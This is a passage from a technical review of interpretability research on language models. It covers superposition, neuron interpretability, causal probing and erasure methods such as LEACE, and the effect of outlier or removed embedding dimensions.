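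Weak correlations also add up when there are thousands of dimensions. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the average for isolated tokens was 0.0014 bits, which corresponds to a typical correlation r of about 0.044 between signs. A common measure of the effective number of dimensions is the participation ratio, which for d dimensions with equal variance is

d / (1 + (d − 1)r²).

This gives 2,560 / (1 + 2,559 × 0.00194), or about 430. By this measure, the signs of all 2,560 dimensions vary roughly as 430 uncorrelated signs would. For tokens in running text, the same calculation gives about 820.

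Low mutual information isn't evidence against superposition either, because superposition can evidently leave pairs of dimensions almost independent. Nalagatla argues that it is evidence, since toy networks with 5 dimensions averaged 0.045 to 0.095 bits. But another toy network, which represented 22 features in 20 dimensions, averaged only 0.005 bits, the same as Mistral.

Nalagatla also calculates that D dimensions allow 3ᴰ − 1 different sign patterns, and concludes that a model doesn't have to squeeze features together. But that is the number of available patterns, while the difficulty in the dog-and-heart example comes from two features being present at once.

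### Flipping the signs

Nalagatla also intervened on the models while they were generating text, reversing the signs of a category's pattern at a late layer and leaving the magnitudes unchanged. Nalagatla measured how much this changed the logits of words from that category. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before turning scores into probabilities. A drop of 10 in a word's logit divides its odds by about 22,000.

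| Model | Change in logits, four or five categories |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −10 to −14 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −19 to −24 |
| Mistral 7B | −5 to −7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5 to −9 |

The table omits animals in Mistral and countries in Qwen3-32B, which did not respond clearly. Flipping the same number of random dimensions usually had a much smaller effect (between 0 and −4 logits), as did flipping another category's pattern after removing the dimensions the two shared. The effect is therefore fairly specific to each category's own pattern, though the margin was narrow for countries in Mistral (−6.2 against −3.9).

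Forcing the dimensions to their expected signs also did little, but most of the strong dimensions already had those signs, so the intervention barely changed the hidden state, as Nalagatla acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. Reversing a coordinate from h to −h moves it by 2|h|, so reversing a whole pattern pushes the hidden state a long way along one direction. That shift explains the result without any special role for signs. Nalagatla instead argues that sign matters and magnitude does not, because both interventions preserve magnitudes.

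Flipping a single dimension had no effect. The drop appeared only when Nalagatla flipped at least 200 to 500 dimensions, and it grew with more. In Qwen3-32B, the dimensions also had to be flipped near the output, at layer 60 of 64. Flipping them at layer 48 had no effect, though the categories were about as easy to read there, perhaps because later layers rebuilt the information from the surrounding text.

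### A different case: MLP neurons

MLP neurons are more likely than hidden-state dimensions to have individual meanings, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes by comparing the neurons with the output of the same MLP blocks, which has as many dimensions as the hidden state.

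Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researchers estimated each unit's effect on this difference, kept the units with the largest effects, and replaced the rest with their average values. Preserving the difference took about 100 times fewer neurons than output dimensions. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons preserved it almost perfectly.

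Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that most neurons are understandable and that the field misread its evidence for superposition. That evidence included a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers, including Cammarata, thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron does.

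The essay also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. By contrast, a 2023 project found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

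The two figures can't be compared to measure progress, because they come from different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one thing that has branched out. A stricter judge might count two, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

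In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a component called the router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

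The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by role. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others were genuinely polysemantic but had only a few roles.

AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely about the right subject. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, ablate the neuron, and feed the predictions back into the model. The predictions repaired 73 per cent of the damage that this method could repair.

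Strong activations seem much more specific to one concept than weak ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most closely tied to one concept also respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic may therefore depend on how much of its range one includes.

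### What a neuron adds

Most of this work is about what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, when it fires. They read these vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

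A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it does one thing when judged by its output. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

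Limits of the J-lens could affect this result. It is a linear approximation averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. The J-lens also translates vectors into words, so it may miss a contribution that no word expresses.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This result and Nalagatla's finding that different layers use different dimensions for the same category seem to conflict, but they could both be true. A direction spread over thousands of dimensions can rotate slightly from layer to layer and keep its meaning, even if the few dimensions that pass a fixed threshold change almost completely.

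Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the same approach to detect harmful text and audit models.

### How many neurons does a model need?

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many of its strongest neurons each model had to keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

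| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. All these shares are well above the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues kept.

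Part of the gap arises because their count excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. When the count includes it, their procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends similar tokens to the same expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the router. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

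These counts do not conflict with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because choosing between "is" and "are" is a narrow decision that uses little of the information the model encodes about a sentence. Keeping the loss low requires preserving predictions about everything in a text. Even if every neuron has one clear function, a full account of a single prediction in a large model may involve hundreds of thousands of them.

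The replication did not test whether each neuron has only one function. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the kind of text matters for this question. A description of a neuron that works on ordinary documents might fail on nonsense, on prompts designed to make a model break its rules, or on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt.

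### Why the neuron results do not transfer to embedding dimensions

Even if every MLP neuron had only one meaning, each hidden-state dimension could still mix many meanings, because a neuron's output can add to every dimension. Mistral has 14,336 neurons in each layer and 4,096 hidden-state dimensions, so each dimension receives a weighted sum of up to 14,336 contributions from every layer. Rotating the hidden state's coordinate axes would mix the dimensions differently without affecting the neurons.

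Nalagatla's own measurements show how widely neurons spread their output. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best single neuron for an unlabelled feature typically matched only 58 per cent of the feature's signs, where chance is 50 per cent. A majority vote of the best 200 neurons matched 79 per cent.

Nalagatla measured how well a single unit separates categories, and neurons and hidden-state dimensions looked about equally good. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best single neuron averaged an AUC of 0.82 and the best single dimension 0.80. The hundredfold difference that Arora and colleagues found is more informative because they measured how many units the model needs for a task.

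Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect MLP neurons and the residual stream to differ. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because it has to carry the output of every layer in a limited number of dimensions. If the neurons were also in superposition, interference would produce too much noise. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the superposition hypothesis holds for embeddings.

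Text embeddings are a further step away, so neither the neuron studies nor Nalagatla's sign patterns are evidence about their single dimensions.

### What each view predicts

Most features seem to lie along directions that cross many hidden-state dimensions, although the individual dimensions are not quite arbitrary. If each feature sat in a single dimension, changing one dimension should change one feature, but Nalagatla flipped single dimensions and found no effect. Rotating the space should also make features much harder to find, but rotation made only a small difference when de Varda and colleagues matched the dimensions of different models.

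Mixed dimensions are equally likely whether those directions are in superposition or at right angles to each other but tilted from the axes. As more features become active, readings should become less reliable in superposition, as they did for "dog" and "heart", whereas features at right angles should not interfere. Nalagatla counted agreements for one category at a time, which cannot distinguish the two cases.

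The views make different predictions about what MLP neurons do when a model has too few of them to give each feature its own. Superposition predicts that neurons will combine unrelated features, while Cammarata predicts that they will cover broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds. Image models trained across a 300-fold range of sizes behaved as Cammarata predicts. The study of 23 language models covers a similar range but counts neurons without interpreting them. Next, inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent claim by labelling what the neurons do.

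## Does the model use the information found in its dimensions?

A probe can read a property that the model never uses. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Dimension 1 of its embeddings records praise, dimension 2 records tense, and the model labels a review positive whenever dimension 1 is above zero. A probe can read tense perfectly from dimension 2, but changing that dimension would never change the label.

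In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. A probe could still tell past from present in other sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The accuracy was 82.9 per cent when the same network was trained on an ordinary sample of the same size.

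Most of the information about tense probably came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Although the training task did not require information about tense, nothing in it favoured removing that information.

### Three ways to change a dimension

The simplest way to ablate a dimension is to set it to zero while the model is running and let the remaining layers continue from there. But if a dimension stays between 38 and 42 for every input, zero is far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Replacing the value with its average, 40, also removes the differences between inputs but stays within that range.

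Translation, in the geometric sense, moves values from one class towards another. To turn past into present, a researcher calculates the mean hidden state of past-tense words, q(past), and of present-tense words, q(present). She then changes each chosen dimension i of a past-tense word to

hᵢ + αᵢ(q(present)ᵢ − q(past)ᵢ),

where αᵢ sets the size of the step. If the two means are 0.5 for past and −0.1 for present, a step with αᵢ = 1 changes a value of 0.4 to −0.2. If the model uses the dimension for tense, it should now be more likely to predict a present-tense form.

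### Reading a property and changing it

Antverg and Belinkov used zeroing and translation to test three rankings of dimensions that they had earlier compared using probes: by a linear probe's weights, the greedy Gaussian search, and the differences between class means. In that comparison, the choice of probe had sometimes affected the results more than the choice of dimensions. These interventions avoid the problem because they don't need a probe to score the result.

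They changed hidden states in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT and recorded which words the model then predicted in English, Spanish and French. An intervention on tense should turn "makes" into "made", but not into "make" or "prepared", so their main measure was the share of words that kept the same base form but switched to another value of the attribute. They also recorded the total share of wrong words.

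About 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in the later layers, could be zeroed without affecting the output. The errors that did appear were mostly common words such as "and", or stray punctuation. One likely reason zeroing had so little effect is that the model could see every word in the sentence, so it only had to reproduce the word, not work it out from context.

Translating dimensions was much more effective than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the 50 dimensions with the largest difference in means changed 1 per cent of the words, none of them in the intended way. Translating the same 50 dimensions changed 49 per cent, and 37 per cent switched as intended.

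The table gives the percentage of intended switches in layer 12 at the point where changing more dimensions stopped helping much. The number of dimensions changed is in brackets.

| Attribute | Probe weights | Gaussian search | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11 (130) | 4 (60) | 17 (110) |
| English tense | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
| Spanish number | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
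| Spanish tense | 31 (130) | 18 (70) | 33 (60) |
| Spanish gender | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |
| French number | 7 (110) | 11 (150) | 33 (120) |
| French tense | 14 (150) | 7 (110) | 15 (90) |
| French gender | 14 (170) | 6 (140) | 20 (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for reading a property from a few dimensions, was the worst for changing it in seven of the eight rows. Ranking by means was usually the weakest with probes, but it was the best for changing the property in seven rows. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. Changing the dimensions chosen by the means ranking also caused more errors of other kinds, so the model seems to use some of them for more than one attribute.

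However, the test favours the ranking by means, because translation moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between its means. The top-ranked dimensions are therefore the ones that move furthest. In the earlier example with two tenses, dimension 2 helped a probe although its mean was the same for both tenses. Translation wouldn't move that dimension, so the test can't show whether the model uses it.

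The steps were also large. Antverg and Belinkov used an α of 8 for the top-ranked dimension, falling to 0 for the lowest. With the means in the example above, an α of 8 would change a value of 0.4 to −4.4, far beyond the typical present-tense value of −0.1. The results show that the output changes when these dimensions are changed by large amounts, which is weaker than showing that the model relies on their normal variation.

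In XLM-R, ranking by weights did about as well as ranking by means, and the Gaussian ranking again did worst. Ranking by means did best in most tests on three monolingual models.

### Removing a direction

Changing a few dimensions may miss a property that lies along a direction across many. Projection removes the whole direction w from a hidden state h:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

For w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), w · h is 10 and w · w is 25. Subtracting the component of h along w gives (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has no component along w, and its component at right angles to w is the same as that of h.

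In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), this operation is the basis of a test for use:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the hidden states.
2. Project out the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project again, until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
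5. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions.

The example with two tenses shows why one round may not be enough. With dimensions 1 and 2, the best linear probe uses the direction (1, −0.8) and is 95 per cent accurate. After projecting out this direction, the mean is (0.39, 0.49) for past-tense verbs and (−0.39, −0.49) for present-tense ones, so a new probe is still 68 per cent accurate. A second round removes the only remaining direction, along with all other information in the two dimensions.

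Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's final layer. The model reproduced 94 per cent of words when they were visible in its input. A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information raised the model's accuracy by 0.2 points. Removing information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered the model's accuracy to 83 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 93 per cent. Across the six properties tested, a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered the model's accuracy.

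A property that the model doesn't use in its final layer may still matter in earlier layers. Removing information about phrase boundaries hurt the model's predictions of masked words most when it was removed from the middle layers.

### Erasing a property in one step

Repeated projection can remove nearly all of an embedding's directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase grammatical relations such as "subject" and "object".

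*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that needs only one step. It is based on a theorem that, for the usual convex loss functions, linear probes can achieve no lower loss than they would by ignoring the embedding if and only if every class has the same mean embedding. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's mean embedding, so if the means are equal, every class gets the same average score.

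LEACE equalises the means with the smallest possible average change to the embeddings:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, and W rescales the space so that every dimension has the same variance and no two are correlated. P then selects the part of the rescaled vector that varies with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to an ordinary projection when the data already have a mean of zero and uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance.

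In the two-tense example, LEACE replaces dimension 1 with 0.8 times dimension 2 and leaves dimension 2 unchanged. The verb with values (0.5, −0.5) moves to (−0.4, −0.5). Both tenses now have a mean of (0, 0), but the two dimensions still share the variation that doesn't come from tense. Setting dimension 1 to zero would also equalise the means, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.36.

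LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes/no property (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 directions, while repeated projection removed 360.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the original BERT experiments. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after each removal. Without any removal, it predicted 94.1% correctly.

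| Property removed | Repeated projection | Equal number of random directions | LEACE | Equal number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With repeated projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases, so the drop isn't evidence that BERT uses those properties. With LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the first column suggests. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per class, gave similar results.

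*LEACE* also reports the effect of erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger models. The prediction error of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. An older erasure method raised it to 3.16, presumably because it also removed other useful information.

### Removing agreement from BERT

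In some cases, removing a few directions has a narrow and predictable effect. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace of BERT's final layer from which a probe could distinguish kinds of verb, such as singular and plural present forms. Three directions were enough for kinds of verb, and four for kinds of noun.

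They then removed one of these subspaces at a single hidden word and had BERT predict the word. The test sentences had a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The author that the senators hurt is okay." Removing the noun directions made BERT less able to choose between "author" and "authors" but barely affected its choice of verb. Removing the verb directions impaired its choice of verb but barely affected its choice of noun. BERT still predicted the right part of speech in each position. Removing the noun directions, for example, lowered the total probability it gave to nouns in the subject position only from 0.85 to 0.82.

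This is good evidence that BERT's word-prediction step uses these directions, although the test had only three sets of 13 sentences, each in four variants. The directions weren't confined to a few dimensions. For parts of speech in general, a subspace of 10 or fewer directions was enough for a probe, but a search restricted to whole dimensions needed about 512. That search was greedy, so a smaller set of dimensions may exist.

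*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) traced the same kind of agreement through BERT's layers. Linear probes could read number from nouns and verbs almost perfectly. But removing the verb probe's directions from noun embeddings did no harm, and neither did the reverse, so BERT uses different directions for nouns and verbs. A single probe trained on both could also read number well, yet removing its directions had little effect at the verb's position.

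Removing number information at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, and removing it at the hidden verb hurt agreement only after layer 9. By then, the information had evidently moved from the noun to the verb's position, mostly through other words in the sentence.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

An altered hidden state may be unlike any the model normally produces, so later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to the property. Removing random directions is the standard check, but it can miss this problem. In the experiment that erased parts of speech from every layer, the two largest Pythia models had errors of 3.57 and 3.20 bits per byte. Guessing each token from its frequency alone would give 2.66. The erasure must have disrupted more than the use of parts of speech, even though random erasure had almost no effect. It also helps to measure how far the intervention moves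 the hidden state and to check whether the output still makes sense.

Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making information the model uses look unused. If two dimensions hold the same value and the next layer uses the larger of the two, removing either one changes nothing. Later layers can also rebuild information that was removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property. Nalagatla's sign-flipping test had an effect only when it changed hundreds of dimensions together. Removing larger groups of dimensions, or erasing the property at every layer, makes such use easier to detect.

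Erasure may also remove information that is only correlated with the property. Past tense often occurs with words such as "yesterday", so a direction that separates the tenses may also carry information about time expressions. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered completely for coarse parts of speech but reached only 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so the erasure had destroyed other information. Even full recovery doesn't prove that erasure removed only the property, because the retrained step may learn to use the labels to make up for other losses.

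Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error directly. They used separate probes to check how fully an intervention changed its target (completeness) and how little it changed another property (selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

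An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

Canby and colleagues tested the methods on BERT's choice of verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The aim was to alter the encoded grammatical number of "boy" without altering that of "keys". No method was reliable in every layer. Switching between singular and plural was far more reliable than trying to remove number altogether, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. This favours translation and similar methods over erasure, although the study did not test LEACE.

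After LEACE gives two classes the same mean, they can still differ in spread, which a nonlinear probe could detect and later layers might use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score may still tend to rank members of one class above members of the other. For example, if one class has the scores 0, 0 and 3 and the other has 1, 1 and 1, both average 1, but the second class has the higher score in two thirds of the pairs made by taking one member from each class.

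### Causal tests on newer models

Recent studies find the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses in much larger models, though they mostly test directions instead of single dimensions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to give false "True" or "False" answers to factual questions, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden state into features. They then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False".

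Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 reversed it for 27 per cent. Removing equal-sized sets that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6 per cent of answers, and removing random sets reversed 1 per cent. General disruption is unlikely to explain these reversals, because the model still always answered "True" or "False" and removing the shared features reduced the hidden state's length by only 5.7 per cent on average.

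The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then reversed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features reversed 8.5 per cent. The removals didn't make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

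Removing a feature changes little if the feature is rarely active, even if its direction closely matches the probe's. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score reversed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 that best matched the probe's direction.

Other probes have failed similar tests. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes on some Qwen3 and Llama 3 models could predict fairly well which animal the model was going to name. But replacing the features the probes had found with those from another prompt generally did not make the model name the other prompt's animal. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the gradient of the model's output, instead of a trained probe, to decide how to change the hidden state.

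Models also differ in whether a readable direction can control the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both text and images. Probes found spatial information in both. Changing a single direction at layer 5 had a clear spatial effect in Chameleon-7B, but changing one direction or even 16 had no clear spatial effect in BAGEL. Chameleon's probes worked about equally well at every layer, although some layers affected its output more than others.

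## Which dimensions do tasks depend on, and does removing the rest help?

Most of the ablations described so far targeted one property, such as tense or grammatical number. Researchers can also remove dimensions without targeting a property and measure how well the system still performs its usual task, such as predicting the next word or finding relevant passages. Outlier dimensions, whose values are extreme for most inputs, are a natural place to start.

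### Outlier dimensions

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate cosine similarity, as Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) recount in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*. For example, suppose one dimension of a 768-dimensional hidden state is always about 40, while the other 767 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The outlier adds about 40² = 1,600 to the dot product of any two hidden states, and each has a squared length of about 1,600 + 767 = 2,367. Two otherwise unrelated hidden states therefore have a cosine similarity of about 1,600 / 2,367 = 0.68, compared with about 0 without the outlier.

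Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, investigated what outlier dimensions do. They ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and recorded the last-layer hidden state from which each model predicts the next token. They ranked the absolute values of all dimensions across all passages. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median absolute value was in the top 1 per cent of this ranking, so it had to be extreme for at least half of the passages.

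This definition leaves out another kind of extreme value. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports values in LLaMA2-7B more than 1,000 times the average, but only for the first token and for tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These values arise in early layers, draw the attention mechanism towards those tokens, and cancel out towards the end of the network. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer.

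The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly when it was intact, when Macocco and colleagues set the outliers to zero, and when they set everything except the outliers to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Intact (%) | Outliers removed (%) | Only outliers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
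| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |

In six of the eight models, removing fewer than 1 per cent of the dimensions lowered accuracy by about 5 to 19 points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed it by more than 0.1 points.

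In most of these models, the outlier dimensions make common words more likely to be predicted. With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" made up 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions. Removing the outliers instead raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

To see how a model ever predicts a rarer word, Macocco and colleagues split each token's logit into two parts. The logit is the dot product of the hidden state h with the token's own vector u, so

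logit = Σ hᵢuᵢ (outliers) + Σ hᵢuᵢ (all other dimensions).

In Pythia, the outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the", even in passages where the model predicted "States". In those passages, the other 5,084 dimensions raised the logit of "States" relative to "the" by more than enough to offset the outliers. The outliers thus act almost like a constant bonus for common words, which the other dimensions must outweigh for the model to predict anything else.

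After 500 training steps, Pythia already overpredicted common words such as "the" and "of", but it had only one of these outliers. Dozens had appeared by step 4,000. Removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at that step and by 5.4 points at step 64,000.

Kaul and colleagues suspected that extreme dimensions don't correspond to any feature of the text, because the same dimensions are extreme regardless of the input. The results for Pythia also show that the values depend little on context, but that a nearly constant value can still help a model's predictions.

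This explanation fits five of the eight models. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits add up to almost nothing. In Stable LM, removing the outliers hurts accuracy but makes the predictions less varied. An earlier study found that BERT predicted more common words without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest this result may come from BERT's different architecture or a different definition of "outlier".

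### Removing half of a text embedding

Text embeddings depend much less on particular dimensions. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders with 384 to 4,096 dimensions on 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. For each share of dimensions they removed, they tried ten random selections, and in a separate test they cut the same share from the end of the vector.

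They scored search results by nDCG@10, which gives more credit the higher relevant passages appear in the top ten. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one passage is relevant and it appears at rank r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

Five of the six encoders kept 94.6 to 99.6 per cent of their original search score after a random half of their dimensions was removed. The sixth, Contriever, lost 12.7 per cent, more than the paper's headline figure of under 10 per cent. All six kept at least 95.4 per cent of their classification score. E5-Mistral kept 90 per cent of its search score with only a tenth of its dimensions. Results varied little between random choices, and removing dimensions from the end of the vector worked about as well.

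### Three explanations that did not work

Takeshita and colleagues first considered anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to cluster in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. If an encoder used only a small part of the space, removing half the dimensions might reduce performance only slightly. They trained BERT and T5 as text encoders and saved copies during training. They expected embeddings from later copies to be more spread out and to lose more performance when half their dimensions were removed. The embeddings did spread out, but the share of the search score they kept after the removal did not fall consistently.

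Correlations between dimensions explained the results no better. If many dimensions rise and fall together, the remaining ones could make up for those removed. T5 copies with more strongly correlated dimensions did tend to lose less performance when half their dimensions were removed (r = 0.45), but such copies of BERT tended to lose more (r = −0.30). The two measures of anisotropy also correlated weakly with the loss, in the expected direction for T5 and the opposite direction for BERT.

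However, the saved copies differed little in anisotropy. T5's score on one measure of even spread stayed between roughly 0.07 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that small changes in anisotropy don't predict robustness, but it can't rule out an effect of larger ones.

The third possible explanation was that performance depends mostly on a few outlier dimensions, which random removal would usually miss. Takeshita and colleagues averaged the embeddings of many search queries and looked for dimensions more than three standard deviations from the mean. They found between 1 and 32 per encoder. In five encoders, removing them had no more effect than removing the same number of other dimensions.

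This contrasts with the last layer of language models, and the difference may come from how constant values affect the output. If a dimension has the same value in every document's embedding, it adds the same amount to every document's dot product with a query, so it cannot change the documents' ranking. In a language model, a constant value in the hidden state is multiplied by a different number for each token in the vocabulary, so it raises some tokens' scores more than others.

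E5-Mistral was the exception. Removing its 32 outlier dimensions gave a search score of 0.651, compared with 0.626 after removing 32 other dimensions, so the outliers seem to hurt its search performance.

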